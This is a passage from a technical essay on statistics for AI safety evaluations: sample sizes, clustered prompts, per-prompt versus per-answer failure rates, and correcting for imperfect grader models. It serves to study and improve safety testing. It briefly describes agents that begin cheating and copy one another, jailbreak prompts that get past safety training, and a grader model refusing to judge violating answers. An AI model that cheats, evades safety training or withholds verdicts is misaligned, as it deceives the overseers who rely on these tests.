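For a one-sided test at the 5% level, the observed difference must be at least 1.645 standard errors above zero. If the true difference were exactly that large, chance would push the observed one below the line half the time. For an 80% chance of clearing the line, the true difference has to be another 0.842 standard errors higher, or 2.487 in all. Squaring 2.487 gives about 6.18, so the number of prompts for each model is

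n = 6.18 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

To detect a fall from 1% to 0.5%, the bracketed term is 0.014875 and the squared difference is 0.000025, which gives 3,679 prompts per model. Kaur reports the same number. A two-sided test, which would also detect a rise, needs about 4,670 per model.

When failures are rare, detecting that one model fails half as often as another takes about 37/p tests per model, where p is the higher failure rate. Showing that a single model's failure rate is below a limit p takes only 3/p tests, provided none fails. With 15,000 tests for each of two models, the assistant's developer could reliably detect a halved failure rate only if the worse model failed at least once in about 400 conversations. If the worse model failed once in 100,000 conversations, detecting the same relative difference would take about 3.7 million tests per model.

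A non-inferiority test can require even more tests, because the margin is usually small. Suppose the old and new models both fail 0.5 times per 100,000 uses, and the developer wants to show that the new model's failure rate is higher by less than 0.1 per 100,000. The developer needs about 62 million tests per model to have an 80% chance of showing this. At these rates, the margin that protects against a slow decline over many releases is far too small to check by direct testing.

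Giving both models the same prompts reduces the number needed if the models tend to fail on the same ones. Miller shows that this pairing subtracts twice the covariance of the two models' scores from the bracket. If the correlation between the scores is 0.5, the number of prompts needed to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% drops from 3,679 to about 1,940. McNemar's test, a standard method for paired pass-or-fail results, shows why. It uses only the prompts on which the models disagree, and tests whether these favour one model by more than chance would explain. Pairing saves few prompts if the models' rare failures hardly overlap.

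*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) provides a free software library for these calculations, including a sample-size calculator that can allow for prompts that are hard for both models. As a demonstration, Chandrahas reanalysed the scores of nine models on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam with 14,042 questions. After a correction for making 36 comparisons, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. These three gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points. Only overall scores were public, so Chandrahas had to treat the models' answers as unpaired. A paired analysis might have found some of these gaps significant.

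### What eight public test suites can detect

Kaur calculated how well eight public suites of safety tests could detect a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%. Their power ranged from 14.9% to 59.3%, so even the largest suite would miss such an improvement about two times in five. At a starting rate of 8%, half the suites would have adequate power to detect a halving.

Testing whether one model is below a limit is easier. Seven of the eight suites have the 299 prompts needed to rule out a 1% failure rate if the model never fails, but none has the 2,995 needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59.4% chance of no failures on AdvBench's 520 prompts and a 73.1% chance on StrongREJECT's 313.

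| Suite | Prompts | Power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Chance of a clean result at 1 in 1,000 | Upper bound after a clean result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 14.9% | 77.9% | 1.19% |
| HarmBench | 400 | 18.7% | 67.0% | 0.75% |
| AdvBench | 520 | 22.6% | 59.4% | 0.57% |
| SafetyBench | 2,100 | 59.3% | 12.2% | 0.14% |

Kaur estimated power by simulating each comparison 8,000 times, and recalculating the figures gives consistent results. For XSTest, adding up the probabilities of every significant outcome gives a power of 14.8%. For SafetyBench, the sample-size formula above gives 59.2%. The chance of a clean result on AdvBench is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%.

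The inputs to this calculation are less reliable than the arithmetic. Kaur took only the number of prompts from each suite and assumed the same failure rates for all of them, so the results don't rank the suites by quality. The lowest power figure comes from XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests, and the highest comes from SafetyBench, a multiple-choice exam. Neither suite counts harmful replies. Kaur acknowledges both points but defends the comparison, arguing that people cite all eight suites as evidence that a model is safe to deploy.

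Kaur also works for APIsec, which sells automated attack simulations for finding security flaws in software and may benefit if customers lose faith in fixed lists of prompts. That is a reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't affect the calculations, which anyone can repeat.

### Where clean results stop being informative

Kaur uses the likelihood ratio to find the rarest failures that a given budget can say much about. Let the elevated failure rate be p and the acceptable one rp, so that r is one half if the acceptable model fails half as often. For n clean trials and a small p, the ratio is approximately

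e^(−np(1 − r)).

Suppose a developer can afford N tests and wants a clean result to multiply the odds of elevated risk by τ or less. Setting n to N and solving for p gives what might be called the feasibility boundary:

p_min ≈ −ln τ / (N(1 − r)).

The table gives the boundary for three budgets when r is one half. The largest budget roughly equals the number of replies OpenAI sampled when it simulated a deployment.

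| Tests | Halves the odds (τ = 0.5) | Cuts them tenfold (τ = 0.1) | Cuts them a hundredfold (τ = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 in 21,600 | 1 in 6,500 | 1 in 3,300 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 72,000 | 1 in 21,700 | 1 in 10,900 |
| 700,000 | 1 in 505,000 | 1 in 152,000 | 1 in 76,000 |

The developer's 30,000 tests are too few for the assistant's limit of 1 in 100,000, because even a clean result would not halve the odds. A clean result from 700,000 tests would cut the odds more than tenfold.

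The difference comes from how many failures a tester should expect to see. On AdvBench's 520 prompts, a model with a 1% failure rate should fail about five times, and one with a 0.5% rate two or three times. A result with no failures is unlikely from either model, but about 14 times less likely from the worse one, so it is strong evidence for the lower rate. If the rates are 1 in 100,000 and half that, both models will almost always pass every prompt. The likelihood ratio is then 0.997, so a clean result provides almost no evidence about which model the tester has.

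Kaur also argues that a clean result can be stronger evidence than a single failure. On 520 prompts, this is true when the elevated rate is above about 1 in 750. But the comparison can mislead, because both results can support the same conclusion. At an elevated rate of 1%, the more dangerous model should fail about five times in 520 prompts, so a single failure is also evidence for the safer model, though weaker evidence than a clean result.

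The boundary depends on the budget, the required odds and the two rates being compared. The calculation also relies on assumptions that usually make the test look better than it is. The formula treats every trial as independent, though many test suites contain close variants of the same prompt. It counts whatever the grader marks as a failure, so a grader that misses half the failures halves the rate the test has to detect. It also assumes that the test prompts resemble real use. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same requirement of 2,995 clean trials for a detector of AI-written text, and similarly warns that documents with shared authors or related prompts can invalidate the calculation.

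A better kind of trial can reach the decision boundary with far fewer attempts. Kaur gives the invented example of a red-team campaign that succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If one such campaign fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of nine. With a fixed set of prompts and a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean trials. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, the odds would fall by only a third when it failed.

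The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the replies to earlier ones. To learn how often the campaign succeeds against dangerous models, a developer has to run it on a model it knows to be dangerous. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never publish the success rate, without which outsiders can't tell how much evidence of safety a failed campaign provides.

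## Repeated answers, similar prompts and error bars

Realistic prompts take effort to write, so the developer might run its 30,000 tests by writing 3,000 prompts and having the assistant answer each one ten times. These answers provide less information than answers to 30,000 different prompts would. An assistant that has refused a request nine times will probably refuse it the tenth time too, so the tenth answer adds little.

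### Chance in the prompts and chance in the answers

A measured failure rate depends on which prompts the tester happened to pick and which answers the model happened to give. Its variance, which is the square of the standard error, therefore has two parts. The between-prompt variance, σ_B², measures how much the probability of failure differs from one prompt to another. The within-prompt variance, σ_W², measures how much the results vary when the model answers the same prompt again. For m prompts with K answers each, the variance of the measured rate is

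σ_B²/m + σ_W²/(mK).

Extra answers shrink only the second term. However many answers the developer collects, σ_B²/m stays the same until it adds more prompts.

If the developer only wants to know how the assistant does on these particular 3,000 prompts, the prompts are no longer a random sample, so the first term disappears. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, makes the same distinction between accuracy on a fixed test and accuracy across all similar questions, using 22 models and three benchmarks. According to NIST's summary, two models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not across the wider population of questions. So a developer could be right that its new model did better on the test and still not know whether it will do better in use.

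The balance between the two parts varies from task to task. The NIST team looked at two sets of reasoning questions, one about simple tables of data and one about whether logical statements were valid, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models answered each table question more consistently than each logic question, but their success varied more from one table question to the next. Repeating questions would therefore help less with the tables than with the logic.

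### From 30,000 answers to about 15,800

The share of the total variance that lies between prompts is called the intra-cluster correlation:

ρ = σ_B² / (σ_B² + σ_W²).

It is 0 if every prompt has the same probability of failure, and 1 if each prompt either always fails or never does. Rearranging the variance formula shows that repeating prompts multiplies the variance, compared with the same number of independent answers, by

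1 + (K − 1)ρ.

This is the design effect. Dividing the number of answers by it gives the effective sample size.

If ρ is 0.1, the design effect for the assistant is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so the 30,000 answers provide as much information as about 15,800 independent ones. If none of them is a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.9 in 10,000 instead of 1.0, or about 190 failures in the first month instead of 100.

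Kaur points out that putting the effective sample size into a formula for independent trials is only an approximation. The design effect describes how widely the number of failures spreads around its average, but the bound after a clean result depends on the chance of getting exactly zero. A beta-binomial model calculates that chance directly. It gives each prompt its own probability of failure, drawn from a beta distribution Beta(a, b) with mean p and a + b = 1/ρ − 1. The chance that all K answers to one prompt are clean is then

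Π (b + i)/(a + b + i), multiplying from i = 0 to K − 1.

Raising this to the power m gives the chance of a clean result on all m prompts, and the upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. For the assistant, with ρ = 0.1, the bound is about 1.4 in 10,000.

| ρ | Design effect | Effective tests | Bound from effective tests, per 10,000 | Beta-binomial bound, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
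| 0 | 1.0 | 30,000 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 1.09 | 27,500 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 | 15,800 | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 5,500 | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 3,000 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

After a clean result, the simpler method is conservative if ρ is right. The beta-binomial bound depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. For example, if all failures came from prompts that each fail one time in ten, ρ would also be about 0.1, but the bound would be 1.5 in 10,000.

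Finding the right ρ is harder. The developer can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because every prompt has the same score. An earlier test in which some answers failed could provide an estimate, but the new model's failures may be concentrated on different prompts. The developer could instead count each prompt as a single trial, which gives a bound of 10 in 10,000 whatever ρ is, or use 30,000 different prompts with one answer each, if it can get them.

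Answers to the same prompt are close to independent if a tester only cares about that prompt. Correlation between answers to the same prompt matters when the tester combines answers to many prompts and generalises to others. In *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, Broadwater (2026) samples the same prompts repeatedly and treats every answer as an independent trial. He acknowledges that shared server conditions could also link the answers, which would make the error estimates too optimistic.

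### Prompts that resemble one another

Even different prompts may not be independent, because test writers often produce many of them from one template. If a test has 25 prompts per template and ρ is 0.1, Kaur calculates a design effect of 3.4, which means that 100 such prompts give about as much information as 29 independent ones.

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems with many versions of each template. Qiu repeatedly drew 100 problems and recorded how much a small model's score varied. The standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but it contained the true score 99% of the time with 100 templates and only 51% with ten.

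The correlation is much weaker in SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix problems in real software. Differences between the 12 code repositories that supply the tasks account for only about 3% of the variance. Even so, 40 tasks from two repositories gave only about as much precision as 26 tasks chosen at random.

Qiu also checked whether a small pilot, using 15 other maths questions, could predict the loss of precision. The simple design effect formula predicted that the standard deviation would be 2.8 times as large with ten templates as with 100, but the measured ratio was 3.5. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas the 100-template test used up much of a limited pool, which made its score steadier than the formula predicts. When Qiu corrected for this, the prediction was almost exactly right. A pilot would be less useful for rare safety failures, since it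 might contain none.

The usual remedy after a test is the clustered standard error, which Miller borrowed from the social sciences. Much of the later work on error bars for language models builds on Miller's 2024 paper or argues with it. If s_i is the score on question i and s̄ is the average of all n scores, the clustered variance is

SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄),

where SE is the ordinary standard error and the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different questions in the same group. When questions in a group tend to succeed or fail together, most of these products are positive and the error grows.

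Miller calculated clustered standard errors for Anthropic models. On DROP, which has about 16 questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so its 9,622 questions gave only as much precision as about 1,030 independent ones. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, a maths test that repeats each question in ten languages, and 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test.

Clustered standard errors are no use for a clean result, because every score equals the average and the formula gives an error of zero. They are also unreliable when there are few groups. Qiu tried a similar method that resamples whole groups from the test itself. With tasks from two repositories, its intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time, and with one repository they never did. Widening the ordinary intervals with a value of ρ from earlier results worked much better, because a test drawn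 from one repository can't show how repositories differ.

Sometimes it is simpler to treat each group of similar prompts as one unit from the start. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, tests whether further training has made a model less safe. Two of the tests have 30 questions each, with six paraphrases of each question. Kaplan resamples whole questions when calculating the error, so that 180 similar prompts aren't counted as 180 independent trials.

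### How many questions a comparison needs

Miller's formula for planning a comparison uses the same split between prompts and answers. Suppose both models answer the same n questions, and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of questions is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + v_A/K_A + v_B/K_B) / δ².

Here ω² is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' chances of success. Pairing makes ω² smaller when the same questions are hard for both models. The terms v_A and v_B are each model's average within-question variance, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per question. Repeating questions shrinks the last two terms in the bracket but not ω².

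In Miller's worked example, detecting a difference of three percentage points takes 969 questions. The arithmetic seems to contain a slip. Each model's scores have a variance of 1/12 and the correlation between them is 0.5, so ω² should be 1/12, but Miller uses 1/9. The correct number of questions is about 727. The formula is sound. In a second example, with 198 questions, going from one answer per question to ten would reduce the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to about 7.

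That example assumes models that often give different answers to the same question. If a model nearly always gives the same answer, the within-question terms are already small and repeats add little precision. The number of repeats to run also depends on the cost of a new prompt.

### Where ordinary error bars fail

Miller's standard errors rely on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent scores roughly follows a bell curve. With few questions or few failures, the distribution of the average is lopsided and the estimated standard error is unreliable. In a real test of tool use with 20 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that some confidence intervals based on these standard errors shrank to a single point and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

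Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of up to 100 questions in related groups. Ordinary and clustered intervals both contained the true rate less often than they should have, and only intervals from a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model contained it as often as they should. The Bayesian method had an advantage because the simulated data came from the same model it assumed. In further simulations where the assumptions about performance did not match the data, the Bayesian intervals still generally did at least as well as the ordinary ones.

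*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to more complicated tests. The software, from the UK AI Security Institute, fits a model with several levels, such as answers within questions, questions within topics and topics within a subject. The estimate for each group also uses data from the other groups, which makes it possible to analyse groups with fewer than 20 results. This is useful for testing agents, where a single task can cost hundreds of dollars.

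In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 47% on 1,257 coding questions and 84% on 6,768 reasoning questions. A plain average would be about 78%, because most of the questions test reasoning. HiBayES puts the overall score midway between the two subjects, at about 65%. Each figure predicts performance in use only if users ask for coding and reasoning in the proportions used to calculate it.

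Borrowing information across topics could be risky in a safety test. If the assistant never fails on nine harmless topics, the statistical model may lower the estimated failure rate for a dangerous tenth topic with little data. Luettgau and colleagues also suggest treating two AI models as equivalent when one's interval lies entirely inside the other's. A release test should not use that rule, because a small sample produces a wide interval that can easily contain the other one, and a developer would again benefit from testing less.

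Error bars can also leave out whole sources of variation. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, accounts for variation from the choice of grader and the wording of prompts. In two applications, one on safety and one on political ideology, the ordinary standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. The corrected intervals would therefore be about two to three times as wide as the ordinary ones, equivalent to a design effect of between 4.5 and 11.

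When one language model grades the answers, more data can make an interval less trustworthy. Messing used votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers, and had language models grade the same pairs. The target value was the average verdict across three graders and five prompt wordings. With one grader and one prompt, the 95% intervals contained the target reasonably often at 100 comparisons but only 78% of the time at 2,000, because the intervals narrowed as the data grew while the grader's bias stayed the same. The experiment shows how far one grader can differ from the average of a panel, but not how accurate that average is.

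Some published intervals are narrower still, because they count only the variation between repeated runs of the same tasks and leave out σ_B². On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents that work through a command line, the published intervals did not overlap for four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Messing's intervals, which also allow for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agents, overlapped for all 16 pairs. Messing's intervals can be wider than necessary for someone who will only use one fixed set-up, but the published ones are too narrow for generalising beyond those tasks.

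### Harmful prompts and harmful answers

When a test collects several answers to each prompt, evaluators can count failures by prompt or by answer, and confusing the two changes what the result means. Kaur gives an example from the Claude 2 model card, Anthropic's description of the model and its tests. On 328 prompts, Anthropic reported four cases of a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of the prompts, with a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%.

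But Claude 2 had answered each prompt five times, giving 1,640 answers. Dividing four by 1,640 gives 0.24%, which is wrong because the four are prompts and the 1,640 are answers. If a case means a prompt with at least one harmful answer, between four and 20 answers could have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total. According to the card, about half the answers in one case were harmful, so the lowest figure is too low. The rate per answer matters for release because users receive answers, and Kaur concludes that nobody can calculate it from the card.

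The two units can differ far more when there are more answers per prompt. In an extreme case, an experiment by Angell and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.6% of requests with a single answer to 74% with 10,000 random answers. Across the five models they tested, the share after 10,000 answers ranged from 17.9% to 99.5%.

None of these figures is a failure rate. If every request had the same chance of a harmful answer, a chance of about 1 in 7,400 per try would be enough for 74% of requests to produce at least one harmful answer in 10,000 tries. The 74% figure matters most for a user who keeps trying. It is also sensitive to grader errors. A grader that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never gave a harmful one.

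The experiment also changed the temperature, from zero for the single answer to 1.0 for the random ones. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to make results steadier. If a model gets a yes-or-no question right 60% of the time at normal temperature, it will get it right every time at temperature zero, and it will always get wrong a question it had been getting right 40% of the time. In Miller's example, this removes the variation within questions but triples the variation between them. A simpler objection for a safety test is that the developer would be testing a setting its users may not have.

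Angell and colleagues collected more than three million answers per model, but used only 313 requests. Their data are very informative about those requests and much less informative about how the models would respond to others.

Larsen's conclusion about how many answers are enough seems more reassuring. For each prompt, Larsen treated the most common label among Llama-3.1-8B's 20 answers as correct and checked how often a smaller sample would agree with it.

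| Answers per prompt | Agreement with the majority of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 92.5% |
| 3 | 95.1% |
| 5 | 96.3% |
| 10 | 97.8% |

Three answers may be enough to find out a model's usual behavior, but a release decision may depend on rare behavior. If a model refuses 18 times and complies twice, the majority label is "refusal", even though the model failed 10% of the time. At that failure rate, three sampled answers would all be refusals 73% of the time, which matches the majority label but misses the failures. With a failure probability of 1 in 1,000, even ten answers would include no failures 99% of the time.

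### Failures that spread

One failure can also make others more likely once a model is in use. Suppose ten agents work on a task together, each independently has a 1% chance of starting to cheat, and the others copy any cheating they see. The chance that at least one starts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, in which case all ten cheat. Each agent would cheat almost ten times as often as it would alone.

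A developer should test such agents as a group, because testing them one at a time would badly underestimate how often they cheat together. It should count the whole group as one trial, as it would a red-team campaign, because counting each agent as a trial would exaggerate the amount of evidence.

The invented assistant holds separate conversations, so one failure should not directly cause another, but a shared cause, such as a faulty update, could still produce several at once. At the tolerable rate of 1 in 100,000, the assistant would average ten failures in its first million conversations. If failures were independent, the chance of 30 or more would be less than one in a million. If they came in batches of ten, the average would be the same, but the chance of 30 or more would be about 8%. There would also be a 37% chance of no failures, so a first month without failures would be much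 weaker evidence that the assistant was safe.

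## Allowing for mistakes by the grader

The bound of 1.9 failures in 10,000 assumes that someone would have recognised any failure among the assistant's 30,000 answers. A person spending two minutes on each answer would need 1,000 hours to read them all, so most large tests use another language model to grade them.

Two numbers describe how good such a grader is. Its sensitivity, or true-positive rate (TPR), is the share of real failures that it flags. Its false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of acceptable answers that it flags.

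*SARSteer* (2025), which presents a safety method for models that process audio, compares its grader's verdicts on 500 answers with labels from annotators who had not seen those verdicts. The grader flagged 183 of the 186 unsafe answers and 43 of the 314 safe ones, so its sensitivity was 98.4% and its false-positive rate 13.7%. In all 43 false alarms, the model had refused and then added harmless material on the same topic, such as advice on prevention.

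A grader can be accurate overall and still be unreliable on the prompts that matter most. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), two people checked a safety grader's verdicts on twelve models and agreed with 88% of them. But on harmful prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, only 58% to 60% of the answers the grader flagged were actual failures.

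### From flags to failures

If p is the true failure rate, the grader flags a share TPR of the failures and a share FPR of everything else. The rate of flags, r, is therefore

r = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p) = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p.

Solving for p gives

p = (r − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to language-model graders. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a grader that looked for similar points in different reviews of scientific papers had a sensitivity of 87.1% and a false-positive rate of 3.2%. If it flagged 10% of pairs as similar, the corrected rate would be (10 − 3.2)/(87.1 − 3.2), or about 8.1%.

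The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies any error in r when the grader is poor at telling failures from acceptable answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the result then becomes unstable. Estimating the grader's error rates from a limited number of human labels adds further uncertainty.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Suppose the assistant's grader has a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, more than a hundred times lower than the rate in *SARSteer*. In 30,000 tests, a perfect assistant would get about 30 flags, and one that failed at the tolerable rate of 1 in 100,000 would get 30.2 on average. Chance alone typically moves the count by five or six, so the developer can learn almost nothing from the number of flags about which assistant it has.

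Counting all 30 flags as failures would give an upper bound of about 13.6 in 10,000, even if every test were independent. Subtracting the expected false alarms doesn't solve the problem either, because a perfect assistant would get fewer than 30 flags 48% of the time, which would make the corrected failure rate negative. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* sets such estimates to zero, which is reasonable for a common event, but a zero here would not be a clean result. The developer would need human labels for about ten million acceptable answers to estimate the false-positive rate with a standard error of 1 in 100,000.

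Having people read the 30 flagged answers is much easier and takes about an hour. Any published rate of rare failures needs this kind of check. If a grader wrongly flagged just 1 in 10,000 acceptable replies, those errors alone would produce a failure rate almost three times the self-harm rate that OpenAI measured for GPT-5.4.

### Failures that nobody reads

Missed failures are a worse problem, because nobody looks at the answers that the grader passes. If reviewers dismiss all 30 flags as false alarms, the developer knows only that the grader caught no failures. The probability that a trial produces a failure and the grader flags it is TPR × p, where TPR is the grader's sensitivity, so the bound on p is the earlier bound divided by TPR. At 80% sensitivity, the bound rises from 1.9 to 2.4 in 10,000, or from about 190 failures in the first month to about 240.

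The 80% sensitivity is itself an estimate. If it comes from a check in which the grader caught 40 of 50 known failures, its 95% interval runs from about 66% to 90%. To keep 95% confidence overall, the developer can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the sensitivity and another 2.5% in the test result. The bound then rises to about 3.5 in 10,000. If the grader had instead caught 400 of 500, the bound would be about 3.1 in 10,000.

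Even if a grader's average sensitivity is high, its sensitivity to the assistant's failures could be close to zero if the assistant mostly fails in a way the grader doesn't recognise. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared several models as graders of answers about human rights. Grok, Gemini and Fanar all had more missed violations than false alarms, while ChatGPT had the opposite. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by as much as twenty to one, partly because its safety filter often refused to judge the answers that contained violations. Such counts depend on how many violations the test contains, but refusals are a hazard for a safety test. If the software records a missing verdict as a pass, it hides the answers that most need attention, so a developer should treat every missing verdict as a flag.

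### Certifying a model with an imperfect grader

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a release test that allows for both kinds of mistake. The test's null hypothesis is that the model's failure rate is at or above a limit, p₀. People and the grader both mark a small set of answers, which gives estimates of the grader's TPR and FPR. The grader alone marks a much larger set.

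A model exactly at the limit should be flagged at the rate

a = FPR + (TPR − FPR) × p₀.

The model passes if its observed rate of flags is below

c = a − 1.645 × √[a(1 − a)/n_J + p₀² × TPR(1 − TPR)/n₁ + (1 − p₀)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀].

Here n_J is the number of machine-labelled answers, and n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of failures and acceptable answers in the human-labelled set. The n_J term allows for random variation in the machine-labelled set. The n₁ and n₀ terms allow for uncertainty about the grader, so the test is stricter when there are few human labels.

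The main example in Feng and colleagues uses a failure-rate limit of 25%, 100 human labels and 10,000 machine labels. Suppose the human-labelled set contains 20 failures and 80 acceptable answers, and the grader flags 18 of the failures and eight of the acceptable answers. The grader should then flag 30% of the answers from a model at the limit, and the formula sets the threshold for the share flagged at 25.0%. The table converts this threshold into a failure rate and compares it with two other tests.

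| Evidence | Measured failure rate must be below |
|---|---|
| 100 human labels only | 17.9% |
| 10,000 machine labels, with the grader's error rates estimated from 100 human labels | 18.7% |
| 10,000 machine labels, with the grader's error rates known exactly | 24.1% |

The 10,000 machine labels hardly help, because 100 human labels are too few to pin down the grader's error rates. Feng and colleagues call the difference between the last two rows the "oracle gap". They also prove that, with large samples, the machine-labelled test is better at passing good models than human labels alone only if

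(TPR − FPR)² > [p₀² × TPR(1 − TPR)/p + (1 − p₀)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/(1 − p)] / [p(1 − p)].

For a model with a true failure rate of 20%, the left side is 0.64 and the right side is 0.57, so the machine labels are barely worth using. If the grader's false-positive rate were 20% instead of 10%, the left side would be 0.49 and the right side 0.88, and the developer would do better to ignore the grader.

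According to the paper's abstract, the method controls false certification in finite samples, but the theorem behind it contains error terms that vanish only as the samples grow. In one of the paper's examples, which used 25 human labels, a hate-speech classifier passed even though it was wrong 41% of the time and the limit was 30%. In the small sample, the grader happened to flag 53% of the correct outputs, which implied that it would flag 67% of the outputs of a classifier at the limit. It flagged only 45% of the large set, so the classifier appeared to be under the limit.

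### Why the test gives little at 1 in 10,000

At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a set of 100 human labels would contain no failures 99% of the time, so it usually couldn't be used to estimate the grader's sensitivity. Collecting 50 natural failures would take about 500,000 human labels. But 30,000 independent human labels with no failures would be enough to certify the model without a grader.

The test would have little power even if the grader's error rates were known exactly. With 30,000 answers, 80% sensitivity and a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000, a model at the limit would get 32.4 flags on average, and a model that never fails would get 30. The formula allows at most 23, so even the model that never fails would pass only 11% of the time. For a model with half the permitted failure rate, machine labels from a grader with 95% sensitivity would be worth using only if the grader's false-positive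 rate were below about 1 in 28,000.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may be inaccurate for rare failures, and suggest Clopper–Pearson bounds instead. These bounds would make the test's error rate more trustworthy, but they wouldn't supply the missing information about the grader.

### Combining human and machine labels

Prediction-powered inference uses the same two sets of labels without estimating sensitivity or the false-positive rate. Suppose a grader flags 12% of a large set and 11% of a small set, and people find failures in 9% of the small set. The grader overcounted by two percentage points on the small set, so the estimate for the large set is 10%. A refinement, PPI++, gives the grader's labels less weight when they agree poorly with the human ones.

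Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction when samples are large. Feng and colleagues likewise found that prediction-powered inference usually passed more good models than their own test did. They still prefer their test for certification because it shows how the grader errs, which helps a developer choose a better grader.

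Constrained maximum likelihood estimates the failure rate and the grader's two error rates together. It chooses the values that best fit all the labels while keeping the error rates within plausible limits. *Robust LLM Performance Certification via Constrained Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, presented at ICLR 2026, takes these limits from existing knowledge of the grader. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates them from the human-labelled set, using 75% intervals.

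On toxic comments and on unsafe answers from a small model, this reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with prediction-powered inference and similar methods. Splitting the answers into groups by the grader's confidence raised the reduction to about 30% when human labels were scarce. If the error is mostly due to chance, the other methods would need roughly 10% and 43% more human labels to match these reductions.

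Such gains depend on failures being fairly common. For PPI++ and for maximum likelihood without constraints, the variance of the estimate with n_M human labels is about

[p(1 − p)/n_M] × [1 − ρ² × n_J/(n_M + n_J)],

where ρ is the correlation between the human and machine labels. The table applies the formula to the assistant's grader, with unlimited machine labels.

| True failure rate | Largest possible cut in variance | 1,000 human labels become worth |
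|---|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 75% | 3,940 |
| 1 in 100 | 71% | 3,440 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 36% | 1,550 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6% | 1,060 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.6% | 1,006 |

When failures are rare, nearly all flags are false alarms, so the machine labels hardly correlate with the human ones. Outside knowledge of the grader's error rates could help more, but it would have to be extremely accurate. Shen and colleagues show that errors in the false-positive rate matter most when failures are rare. With the assistant's grader, underestimating this rate by 1 in 10,000 would add about 1.25 in 10,000 to the failure rate calculated from the flags. At a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, underestimating the sensitivity by ten percentage points would add about 0.14 in 10,000.

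### Checking the grader

When failures are rare, a developer learns more about the grader's sensitivity by planting known failures among the test answers and counting how many the grader flags. The planted failures can come from older models, red teams or a model trained to misbehave. If the grader catches all of 59 planted failures, its sensitivity to failures of that kind is above 95%, with 95% confidence. To show with the same confidence that its sensitivity is above 99%, it would have to catch all of 299.

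Planted failures may be easier for the grader to spot than the new model's own. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing one set of error rates for several models assumes the grader behaves the same way on all of them. A developer should therefore include subtle failures among the planted ones and report sensitivity separately for each kind.

The developer also needs to test the grader on good answers, since a grader that flagged everything would catch every planted failure. *Prior Audit-Repair Context Shifts LLM Verifier Thresholds Toward Leniency* (2026) notes that a low false-alarm rate may only reflect a reluctance to flag, so that rate shouldn't be trusted on its own. Apparent false alarms also need checking. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), researchers planted false claims and examined 25 cases in which a grader had flagged an answer that avoided the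 planted claim. None was a clear false alarm, and 22 of the answers contained some other error.

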